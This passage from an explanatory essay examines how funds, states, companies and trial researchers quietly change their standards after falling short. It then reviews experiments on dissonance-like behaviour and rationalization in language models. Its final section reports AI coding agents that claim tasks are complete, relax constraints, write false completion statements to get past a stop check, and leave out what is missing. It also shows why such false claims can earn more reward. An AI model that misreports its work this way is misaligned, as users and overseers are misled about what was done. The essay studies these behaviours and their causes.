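A fund that adopts a new index can also apply it to past returns. Suppose a fund gained 49% over five years while its benchmark gained 50%. If it switches to an index that gained 47%, its next prospectus can show it two points ahead over the same five years. The fund has to disclose the old index for one more year and can then stop mentioning it.

Mullally and Rossi found that the indexes that funds added had returned 0.83% less than the funds' existing indexes over the previous year, 2.39% less over five years and 4.81% less over ten. Some of these changes could be innocent, since a fund that has switched from investing in large companies to small ones should use an index of small companies, whatever that index has returned. But according to ThinkAdvisor (2022), the added indexes had also returned 5.56% less over five years than the indexes that best matched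 the funds' actual strategies. If funds were only correcting a mismatch, that difference should be close to zero.

Mullally and Rossi found that funds were more likely to change benchmarks if they had performed poorly, charged high fees or were probably sold through brokers. Over the next five years, funds that changed benchmarks attracted $70 million more from investors than funds that did not, although they still did worse than their peers. Mullally and Rossi conclude that the changes fool investors. That seems likely, but the changes were not randomly assigned, and a company that changes a fund's benchmark may also be spending more on advertising. *Credit Where It's Not Due* describes a similar pattern in bond funds. They rarely changed benchmarks, but when they did, they tended to pick an easier one after a bad period, and the extra money came in only for a time.

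Another study suggests that many changes make benchmarks more accurate. Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* (2024) summarizes this work by Chen, Evans and Sun, which covers 3,706 funds and 662 benchmark changes. In 2008, funds holding 45% of the assets in the sample had a benchmark that didn't match their investment style. By 2020 that share had fallen to about 28%, mainly because specialized funds had switched to an index that did match. Mullally and Rossi's figures imply about 2,400 changes, so the two teams seem to have counted different things. Their findings are compatible, because an average drop in benchmark returns can come from a mixture of honest corrections and changes that flatter the fund.

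It is hard to tell from a prospectus whether anyone at the fund believes in the new index. Applying it to past years proves little, because the SEC requires those figures and a manager could sincerely think the old index was always wrong. Pay contracts would be more informative. In *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers*, Evans, Gomez and colleagues found that 71% of managers' pay depended on a comparison with similar funds. If a company advertises an easy new index but still pays its manager by a harder comparison, it probably chose the index to make the fund look better.

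Mullally and Rossi propose that funds compare past returns only with the benchmark they used at the time. A fund could still change its benchmark for the future. Under the same rule, the runner could aim for 3:30 of moving time in her next marathon, but her last one would still count as 3:52.

### The score that counts as "proficient"

The No Child Left Behind Act required US states to bring all students to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics by 2014, but let each state write its own tests and choose its own passing score. That score is an aspiration level in the sense used here, though educators call it a standard. A state could lower it and report more proficient students without teaching them anything more.

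The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, compares states' passing scores using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test taken by samples of students in every state. Suppose 70% of a state's students pass the state test, and 70% of them score at least 229 on NAEP. The state's passing score is then roughly equivalent to 229. If 80% pass a few years later but NAEP results haven't changed, the equivalent score must be lower, and "proficient" has become easier to reach.

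The table shows what happened when states substantially changed their tests. Each case is one state's test in one subject and grade. The first row totals figures from *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009), and the other rows come from *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (NCES, 2011).

| Period | Cases | Became harder | No clear change | Became easier |
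|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | 58 | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| 2007–2009 | 34 | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| 2005–2009 | 79 | 25 | 14 | 40 |

In the first two years, states made "proficient" easier to reach about twice as often as they made it harder. In grade 8 reading, all seven clear changes lowered the standard. Viadero (2009), in *NCES Finds States Lowered ‘Proficiency’ Bar*, at first overstated these results by reporting that a majority of states had made their tests less rigorous. The corrected figure is nearly half of the cases where states had changed their tests.

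Between 2007 and 2009, however, most changes to passing scores were increases. The approaching deadline alone should have led states to keep lowering them. One possible reason they didn't is that different states changed their tests in each period, and states whose scores were already low had less to gain from lowering them again.

NCES warns that the method could match any two sets of numbers, including results of tests that measure unrelated skills. In 2009, schools' results on the state test and NAEP correlated at 0.7 or more in 44% to 69% of states, depending on the subject and grade. A pass rate can also rise because teachers concentrate on what the state test covers. Among 40 states that kept comparable tests from 2007 to 2009, state and NAEP results differed on students' progress in 22 to 26, and the state results were usually more favourable. In those states, the test may have become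 a worse proxy for skill in reading or mathematics even though the passing score had not changed.

States later raised their passing scores sharply. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, followed 48 states and found that 26 had a grade 4 reading passing score below NAEP's "Basic" level in 2013, compared with one in 2019 and two in 2022. Preliminary NCES figures for 2024 show three of 51 below that level. The federal comparisons may have embarrassed states into raising their scores. But many states also adopted shared curriculum standards in those years, and Congress replaced the law in 2015, so publicity is unlikely to be the only cause.

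Oklahoma provides better evidence about motives. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* says the state reported a 24-point rise since 2022 in the share of fourth graders proficient in reading, without revealing that officials had lowered the passing scores. A news organization then obtained state records showing that, with the old passing scores, the 2024 results would have been the same as in 2023 or slightly worse. People who believe they have improved a measure usually mention that they changed it, so this looks like an attempt to present the results favorably, though the officials may have thought the new passing scores were more sensible. Parents who saw only the announcement could sincerely have believed that reading had improved.

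In Pennsylvania, the public learned of a proposed scoring change before it could take effect. Months after students took their tests in spring 2026, officials proposed new scoring that would put more of them in the "advanced" category (Redelmeier, 2026, *Pennsylvania state officials want to change cut scores for tests students took months ago*). The State Board of Education rejected the proposal, and its members complained of "communication breakdowns" (Redelmeier, 2026, *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores*). The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, since states sometimes set passing scores after students have tried a new test. But officials could not make the change quietly, because the board had to approve it.

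### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies that promise to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions usually name a year, so the outcome can be checked later. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (9%) had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31%) had "disappeared". They explain in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that "disappeared" means they could find no information about the outcome in 2020 or later.

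Only 9% of the companies failed if all of the missing targets were met, but 39% failed if none were. The true figure is probably nearer 39%, because companies like to announce successes, but some may have said nothing because they merged with others or stopped publishing environmental reports.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) includes the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its climate target for that year. It had set two new targets instead, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. This differs from sour grapes because the airline did not suggest that cutting emissions was less important than it had thought. The new targets sound ambitious, but they also gave the airline years before anyone could check whether it had met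 them.

Companies may have little reason to report a failure. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures, no significant stock market reaction, and no noticeable change in the environmental scores that rating firms gave the companies. But announcing the targets had improved both media coverage and those scores. A company can therefore look successful just by making a promise, and making it publicly does little to hold the company to it if nobody checks the result.

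*Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) is more reassuring. It reports that rollbacks of net zero targets "remain the exception" and that the number of such targets grew in 2025 despite political opposition. This doesn't contradict the 2020 findings, because most net zero targets are decades from their deadlines and a company can easily keep one on its website until then. The 2020 targets are more informative, since their deadlines have passed.

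The public record can't show what managers at these companies thought. Some may have decided that the old target measured the wrong thing, and others may have hoped that everyone would forget it. Internal budgets and bonus schemes would help to tell them apart. If a company still tracks the old figure privately and pays bonuses for reducing it, its managers haven't given up the goal and have only stopped discussing it publicly. Managers who cancelled the projects meant to reach the old target have probably given it up, whatever the new target is.

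### Trials that report a different outcome

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to publicly register its primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment works. If they register deaths as the primary outcome for a heart drug but emphasize hospital visits in the published article, they have changed their standard. This can easily make a useless drug look effective, because if researchers have enough outcomes to choose from, the drug will probably seem to improve at least one by chance.

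COMPare's *Tracking switched outcomes in clinical trials* checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 2015 and January 2016. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). The 58 include trials that left out lesser outcomes or added new ones without disclosing it, so the figure is not a count of trials that switched their main outcome. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes that researchers had specified in advance.

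A wider review, published in 2015 by Christopher Jones and colleagues, found a lower figure for primary outcomes. It pooled 27 studies that had compared planned outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined whether the changes favoured statistically significant results, which they did in about half of the trials. In the other half, researchers may have switched outcomes through carelessness or because a measurement proved impractical.

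Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The replies, some of which appear in a table in *COMPare*, show how people defended the changes. One correspondent wrote that specifying outcomes in advance matters, but "it is not an altar at which to worship", and that the original choice can turn out to be wrong. That's true, and the reporting guidelines that most medical journals endorse let researchers change an outcome after a trial has started, provided that the article says so. Someone who openly revises a goal likewise adopts a new target while admitting that she missed the old one.

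These replies suggest that some people sincerely see nothing wrong with switching, though they were also defending their reputations. A 2004 study by An-Wen Chan and colleagues comes closer to testing what researchers believe. They compared the confidential plans of 102 Danish trials with the published articles, and asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said they had not, although the documents showed otherwise. Some may have lied, and others may have forgotten the missing measurements or never counted them as outcomes. A better test would be to look at a team's next trial. Researchers who really think hospital visits are a better measure than deaths should register hospital visits as its primary outcome.

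Registration seems to have changed what trials find. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become normal for such trials, only 2 did. This fits the laboratory evidence that people bend a standard less when they commit to it beforehand. But the study only compares two periods, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large benefits by 2000. The COMPare results also suggest that registering an outcome isn't enough, because most of the articles with discrepancies got past the journals' editors.

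### Choosing a flattering comparison

Published records can't show how managers come to prefer an easier target, so researchers have also run experiments. In *Reluctant to change*, Audia and Brion (2006) studied how decision makers respond when two performance measures disagree and one is more important than the other. In both an experiment and a field study, the decision makers responded in self-enhancing ways, protecting a favourable view of their own performance. For example, if a hotel's profits fall while its guests become more satisfied, a manager can avoid changing anything by deciding that satisfaction was always the better guide.

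Managers can also keep the measure and change the companies they compare themselves with. In Audia, Brion and Greve's *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations* (2015), participants were more likely to pick weaker and less similar organizations when the researchers had primed them to feel good about themselves than when they wanted an accurate assessment. These comparisons also made people less likely to see a failure and less inclined to make changes.

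This is better evidence of what managers believe than a prospectus or an annual report. Managers who compare their company with a weak rival only to impress shareholders should still notice that it is doing badly and try to fix it. If they stop trying, they have probably convinced themselves. IESE Insight's summary of the work also suggests that managers may be biased without realizing it. The same test could apply to the mutual funds. If a company advertises an easier benchmark but also replaces the fund's manager, it evidently still believes the fund has done badly.

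Firms sometimes change the companies they compare themselves with for reasons other than looking better. Luger, in *Who depends on why*, used data that followed firms over time and found that they changed these comparisons as their needs changed. One of those needs is to assess themselves accurately. A regional bank that has grown into a national one may pick tougher rivals because it can no longer learn much by comparing itself with the old ones.

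### Treating the measure as the goal

People can also come to believe in a new target without having failed at the old one. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when people treat a proxy measure as if it were the thing it stands for. Suppose a bank wants loyal customers and pays its branch managers according to a satisfaction survey. A manager who starts to see the survey score as the goal may urge customers to give top marks, and be pleased to get them even from customers who are about to move their accounts elsewhere.

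*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects managers' tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as a substitute for the strategy itself. The results supported the prediction that managers would do this if their pay depended on the measure, but less so if it depended on several measures of the same strategy. Having several measures presumably makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the goal.

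Unlike sour grapes, surrogation can happen to people who aren't disappointed and have nothing to defend. It can also lead people to believe in a target that was adopted for show. For example, a state might lower its passing score to impress voters and then reward head teachers for the number of students who pass. After a few years, the head teachers could sincerely think that passing is what it means to read well. A researcher could test for this by offering them a programme that improves children's reading but slightly lowers pass rates, and seeing who accepts.

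Using several measures protects against mistaking one number for the goal, but it may also give managers like those in Audia and Brion's studies more numbers to choose from when one is bad. An organization could avoid this by deciding before the results come in how much weight each measure has.

### A charity that changed its goal openly

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. Unlike the fox, which could not reach the grapes, the foundation had then largely achieved its goal, but it still had a national network of volunteers.

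In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills found that many of those volunteers valued the foundation for more than its work on polio and thought it could survive by taking up another cause. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would work on birth defects, among other things, and it still does so as the March of Dimes. Sociologists call this goal succession, which means replacing a goal that an organization has reached or can no longer pursue.

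The leaders and staff had selfish reasons to keep the organization going, since they would otherwise have lost their positions. But they did not need to change what counted as defeating polio, and donors who cared only about polio could see that the goal was new and stop giving. The case would have been different if the vaccine had failed and the foundation had then claimed that its real purpose had always been to bring neighbours together, though donors could have checked that claim against twenty years of fundraising posters.

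## Psychological experiments repeated on language models

Researchers have much more control when they study language models than when they study organizations, where they depend on the records they can find. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of human text to predict how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times, erase its memory between runs and sometimes examine the calculations inside it. The text it learned from includes people making excuses for their failures and psychology books explaining why people do so. A model might therefore learn to make such excuses itself, or only to repeat what psychologists have written about them.

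### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first of two studies, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The instructions said it could freely choose which kind of Putin essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin and had it rate him on four 7-point scales, such as how good a leader he was. The ratings shifted towards the position GPT-4o had argued, with an effect size (d) of 3.78 between the two kinds of Putin essay.

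In half of the second study's 900 runs, GPT-4o could choose which essay to write, and in the other half the researchers assigned it one. They had predicted that having a choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of acting freely.

| Essay | Average rating when ordered | Average rating when free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
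| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| d between for and against | 3.23 | 4.18 |

(The ratings are standardized scores, in which 0 is the average of all runs.)

Most of the effect did not depend on choice, since the gap under orders was about three-quarters as large as the gap under choice. Compared with the matching statistics essays, choice added 0.29 to the effect of praising Putin and 0.27 to the effect of criticizing him. Without that comparison, choice seems to matter more for praise, partly because it also slightly raised the ratings after the statistics essays.

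GPT-4o might have written more convincing essays when it could choose. To check, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that the researchers confirmed the result with essays about the presidents of China and Egypt.

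It is misleading to compare this d of 4 with results from experiments on people, where it would be extraordinary. The spread of scores used to calculate it comes from repeated runs of one model, which probably differ from each other much less than people do. According to Harvard Gazette, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticize him. Each essay would account for about half of that difference. As a share of the scale, the effect of one essay is roughly twice the effect that arguing for higher fees had on students in the 39-laboratory replication, whereas the corresponding d is about ten times as large.

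### Whether earlier text explains the shift

A model generates each answer from everything in the conversation so far (its context window). If the conversation contains 600 words of praise for Putin, more praise is a likely continuation. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argued that this is enough to explain the results. They repeated the first study three times, and in some runs they supplied the essay themselves. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether or not the model had written it.

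That is a strong objection to calling the basic shift dissonance, because someone who only reads an essay has done nothing that needs justifying. Dissonance also requires a conflict, and a person who dislikes Putin has none when writing an attack on him. Yet GPT-4o's ratings moved about as far after criticism as after praise. Dissonance could produce that pattern only if the model started from a fairly neutral view.

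However, the critics' new runs varied who wrote the essay, not whether the model could choose, so they don't explain why choice enlarged the shift. On that point, Cummins and colleagues argue more generally that trivial changes in wording often alter a model's output in ways that make no sense to people. The two instructions did differ in more than the freedom they gave, since one was a request with a reason and the other was a flat order. Researchers could test whether the ratings depend on the choice or on the tone by writing dozens of versions of each instruction, including courteous orders and blunt offers of a choice.

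In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) presented new data that they said invalidate the critics' evidence. They also denied having treated the model as human, noting that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and said it was no sign of sentience. Both sides accept that a model's behaviour comes from processing the text it is given, but they disagree about whether "dissonance" is a useful name for the resulting pattern.

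### Textbook participants

The 39 laboratories failed to find the effect of choice that the classic theory predicts, so GPT-4o behaved more like the participants in a psychology textbook than like real students. Perhaps it had learned from such books that people change their minds more after a free choice, and continued the conversation accordingly. Lehr and colleagues used an instruction typical of dissonance experiments, which would have made the situation easier to recognize. But according to the textbooks, people hardly change their minds when they act under orders, and GPT-4o's ratings changed a lot even then, so the textbooks explain at most the extra shift that came with choice.

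To test whether language models reproduce psychological effects they have read about, researchers could train a model on documents describing a made-up effect in people, then see whether the model shows it in an experiment.

Ordinary writing could also have taught GPT-4o to respond to choice. Someone who chooses to praise a politician usually likes him, but someone ordered to praise him may not. A program that predicts what a writer will say next should therefore predict a higher rating after a free choice. Bem thought that people make the same inference about themselves, which requires no discomfort. The inference also follows from Cushman's formula, because liking Putin explains choosing to praise him better than it explains obeying an order to do so. The preprint's title refers to "cognitive consistency", a broader idea that includes Bem's theory. The title of the published article, *Kernels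 of Selfhood* (2025), refers to "cognitive dissonance", which fits this explanation less well.

If this explanation is right, the effect doesn't depend on the model treating the essay as its own. Researchers could present the same essay as a stranger's, tell the model whether the stranger had a choice, and ask it to predict how the stranger would rate Putin. If choice affected the prediction in a similar way, that would suggest GPT-4o had drawn an ordinary inference about a writer.

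### Sticking to an answer

Models sometimes treat text differently if it carries their own name. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma answered 2,000 questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. It then received advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and gave a final answer. Because the second model was invented, the researchers could choose whether its advice agreed with Gemma's first answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see that answer or only "xx" in its place.

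Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, the rates were 85% and 39%. Gemma wasn't just copying what it saw, because in an easier task, identifying which of two numbers was even, it usually corrected a wrong answer the researchers had substituted for its own.

In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and Gemma now changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

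This seems to conflict with the finding that Putin ratings follow an essay regardless of its author. One possible reason is that an essay's arguments and praise can influence a rating whoever wrote them, whereas a bare "b" shows only that somebody chose it. The label is also part of the text the model processes, so Cummins and colleagues could accept this result too. But the result counts against their stronger claim that a model can't meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's.

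Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency and compare it with the way people come to prefer what they have chosen. Some of the bias could be sensible, because Gemma's answers are partly random and an earlier answer is a little extra evidence about which option is right. But an answer from a similar model would also be evidence, and Gemma gave it no noticeable weight. The data don't establish that the model has a drive for self-consistency. People seldom reverse an answer in their next sentence unless something has happened in between, and a model could have learned that pattern without any wish to be consistent.

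The same experiments also found the opposite of stubbornness. Suppose a model is 75% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice an average of 2.58 times as strongly as it should under the rule. In this example, that would leave it only about 27% confident. GPT-4o also stuck to visible answers and gave too much weight to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. They suggest that models may defer to others because developers train them to please human raters.

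Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, also use the term "cognitive dissonance" for how models respond to contrary evidence. They tested GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B on 12 health claims, citing sources that ranged from an anonymous internet user to the World Health Organization. Their score divides each change of opinion by the strength of the source and of the evidence. They conclude that all four models were immune to persuasion on clearly false claims, but Llama's average score on those claims was 0.26, higher than the 0.17 Qwen scored on merely overstated claims, where they say it was persuaded. Changing an opinion because a health authority cites a large trial can also be reasonable. The experiment measures how easily models change their opinions, and provides little evidence about whether they justify what they have done.

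### Political motives

Motivated reasoning requires wanting a particular conclusion, and it is unclear what conclusion a model with no assigned character would want. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of American political opinion on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party about an energy law.

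The team checked whether the situations that raised or lowered people's support for a policy did the same for the models. Across the comparisons they could make, the highest correlation between the human and model results was 0.53, and most were below 0.3. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough to be included in all four studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer so often that the team couldn't include it in any.

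The mismatch is not surprising, because a model with no party has nothing to defend when it is instructed to justify a party affiliation. But in one of the studies, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles, and those models still didn't reproduce the human pattern. Earlier work by Saloni Dash and colleagues, which Pate and colleagues cite, did find humanlike motivated reasoning in models playing an assigned character. So the result may depend on how much of a character the model has to play.

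These results also slightly weaken the textbook explanation of the Putin result, that models copy published findings. The four studies appeared between 2013 and 2016, so some of the models may have been trained on text about them. If models reproduced every finding in their training data, they should have reproduced these. But dissonance is much more famous, so the textbook explanation is still possible.

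### Reasons that come after the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked whether that reasoning sometimes defends a conclusion the model has in effect already reached. They tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a statement that an expert favoured a certain option. Another was that option, inserted into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply.

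Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model answers B without the hint and A with it. A model that answers A both times would have reached that answer anyway. They kept only cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint, so a reader could easily confuse the two kinds of reasoning.

They then trained probes, which are small programs that look for patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict to some extent whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Given one case where it would switch and one where it wouldn't, the probes gave the first a higher score 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question or hint, compared with 50% for guessing. After the reasoning was complete, probes distinguished the two kinds of case better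 than GPT-5-nano, a model that had read the full reasoning.

Festinger had to infer from a rating what a student had been thinking, whereas a probe can detect information that a model's written reasoning leaves out. The probe doesn't prove that this information caused the answer, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave that question open. "Motivated" is also a strong word for these cases. Trusting an expert can be reasonable, and the fault is in presenting the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Kunda's students had a reason to want to be extraverted or introverted, but nothing in this experiment shows that a model wanted the answer to be A.

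The most effective hint appeared as the model's own earlier reply, which fits Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers. But the next instruction in that version was to explain its reasoning, which comes close to asking the model to defend the answer.

### Programming the theories into agents

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tried to build these habits into a model rather than look for them. They used Google's Gemma 2 to play characters in simulated experiments. The Festinger agent listed its character's attitudes and beliefs, checked for conflicts with what the character was doing, and chose a way to resolve them. The Aronson agent checked only for conflicts that threatened the character's view of themselves. The Bem agent worked out what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation they were in, and what such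 a person would do in it. A plain agent had none of these steps.

One simulation repeated Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the pegs, with payments of $5 and $200 instead of $1 and $20. The table shows how enjoyable each group rated the task on a scale from −5 to +5.

| | Students in 1959 | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised the task for a small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
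| Praised the task for a large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Did not have to praise it | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

After agreeing to praise the task, the plain agent rated it 0.75 to 0.93 points higher than when it had not, although Matyas and colleagues write that it showed no attitude change in any experiment. The only effect it failed to reproduce was that of the small payment. We would expect this if earlier text simply carried over into the rating, as Cummins and colleagues argue. In the other two simulations, the plain agent did behave as described. In one, the experimenter told characters that they had to eat a dead earthworm and later let them measure it instead. The plain agent always measured it, while the Bem agent ate it 86% of the time, close to the 80% of people who did so in the original study.

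The success of the other agents is weak evidence about people or models, because the researchers kept adjusting the simulations until the expected results appeared. They even told the Festinger agent in its instructions that people usually rationalize what they have done rather than reverse it. All three theories also reproduced the main pattern in every experiment, so the simulations can't show which one is right. Matyas and colleagues claim only that each theory is sufficient to produce the effects under suitable conditions.

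The early failures are more informative. Some characters treated turning the pegs as meditation, so they had no boring task to justify. Others helped the experimenter out of kindness, which made the payment irrelevant. The researchers had to give the characters memories that the task was tedious and that $5 was very little money. Students in 1959 may not have needed such prompting, but these failures show how much an experiment on dissonance depends on participants seeing the situation as the experimenter does.

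### From ratings to goals

At least four of these studies used GPT-4o or its smaller version, and most of the other models are small ones that anyone can download. Much stronger models are now available and may behave differently. Anyone who repeats the Putin experiment on them should also change the wording and the subject, because newer models may have learned from articles about the original experiment and the dispute over it.

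The experiments also measured changes that last only as long as a conversation. Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory, so each run began without the earlier essays. A student who talks herself into supporting higher fees can keep that opinion afterwards, but GPT-4o's rating of Putin doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Prompts don't alter the numbers stored in a model during training, so these experiments can't show that any lasting preference has changed. A temporary change could still matter when a model works on one task for hours, because it may have to rely entirely on its instructions and its own earlier comments to work out its goal.

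None of these studies set a model a target and let it fall short, and the one about Putin measured an opinion rather than a goal. Suppose researchers ask a model to make a program run in under 3.5 seconds, and its best version takes 3.9, of which 0.5 is spent loading data. They could ask the model whether it has met the target, and ask other copies of it the same question about the same result, presented as someone else's work. If the model leaves out the loading time only for its own program, it is bending the standard in its own favour, as the runner does with her watch. The researchers could then give it more time. If it keeps trying to shorten the loading time, it is still pursuing the original target, even if it has just said the target was met. They could also test versions of the model from before and after its developers trained it with rewards, to find out whether the habit came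 from human text or from that later training.

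## AI agents rewarded for appearing to succeed

The models in those psychological experiments gained nothing by seeming to succeed, but training can reward models for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more common. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests or another model. Developers use this method to train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. A grader can reward only what it detects, so when work is hard to check, an agent may learn to make it look successful.

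### A task with ten parts

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a task has ten equally valuable parts, two of them hard. An agent that does eight and says so earns 0.8. Another agent does the same eight, calls the other two "future work" and reports that the task is complete. It earns 1.0 if the grader accepts this and 0.5 if the grader notices. If the grader notices with probability p, the false claim earns on average

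(1 − p) × 1.0 + p × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5p

If a false claim has a 20% chance of being noticed, its expected reward is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for honesty. Honesty has the higher expected reward only if that chance is above 40%. If a false claim earned nothing when noticed, the threshold would fall to 20%.

The same rewards affect whether the agent attempts the hard parts. If it tries them, succeeds with probability q and otherwise reports honestly, it earns 0.8 + 0.2q on average. Skipping them and claiming to have finished earns 0.9, so trying is better only if q is above one half. (Trying first and making the false claim only after failing would earn slightly more, unless the training also penalizes long attempts.) We should therefore expect agents to skip the hard parts and claim success mainly on tasks near the limit of what they can do.

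Three different agents could earn that 0.9. The first has changed its goal from doing the task to getting only the grader's approval. The second reinterprets the goal, as the runner does with her watch, by taking "complete" to mean that every part was either done or mentioned. The third still judges the task as its user would but misreports the result. All three submit the same report and get the same reward, so the reward alone does not lead training to favor one over the others.

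An incentive also doesn't prove that models respond to it. A 2025 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, argued that training on human feedback had unintentionally taught models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in that paper's code, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. It corrected the bugs for one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim, but it does not dispute that such training creates an incentive to mislead.

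### Work that agents report as finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, reported success and played down what was missing. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

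For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote async versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

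Greenblatt saw the same pattern when an AI reviewer pointed out an omission. The agent often replied that the omission was future work or a documented limitation, or that there was no time, although nobody had set a time limit. But when Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically replied at once that it had not.

These admissions count against the idea that the agents had reinterpreted the task. A runner who sincerely counts only moving time will say yes when asked whether she broke 3:30. The agents' answers suggest that they could still apply the user's standard and had left the bad news out of their reports. However, the question itself may have produced the admissions. A model might check its work against the instructions only when asked, or a doubtful question might lead it to confess to almost anything. Asking the same question after tasks that the agent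 really had finished would show how often it admits to failures that didn't happen.

Some of Greenblatt's other examples are closer to the fox or the runner:

- When a reviewer said that an experiment didn't do what the instructions required, the agent often kept it and argued that it was useful anyway, for instance as a control. This looks like sweet lemons, though Greenblatt notes that agents may also have sensible reasons not to delete things.
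- On hard tasks with complicated constraints, agents often relaxed the constraints, and only sometimes mentioned it. This changes the standard, unless the agent had simply misunderstood it.
- Greenblatt set up a check that let an agent stop only after it wrote that it had thoroughly completed the task. It sometimes wrote this when it wasn't true, which looks like plain misreporting.

This is mostly one person's experience, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Greenblatt says his tasks were longer, more difficult and harder to check than most people's. He thought it about 70% likely that the exact problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar ones to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about the quality of the work.

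### Reflexes or a goal

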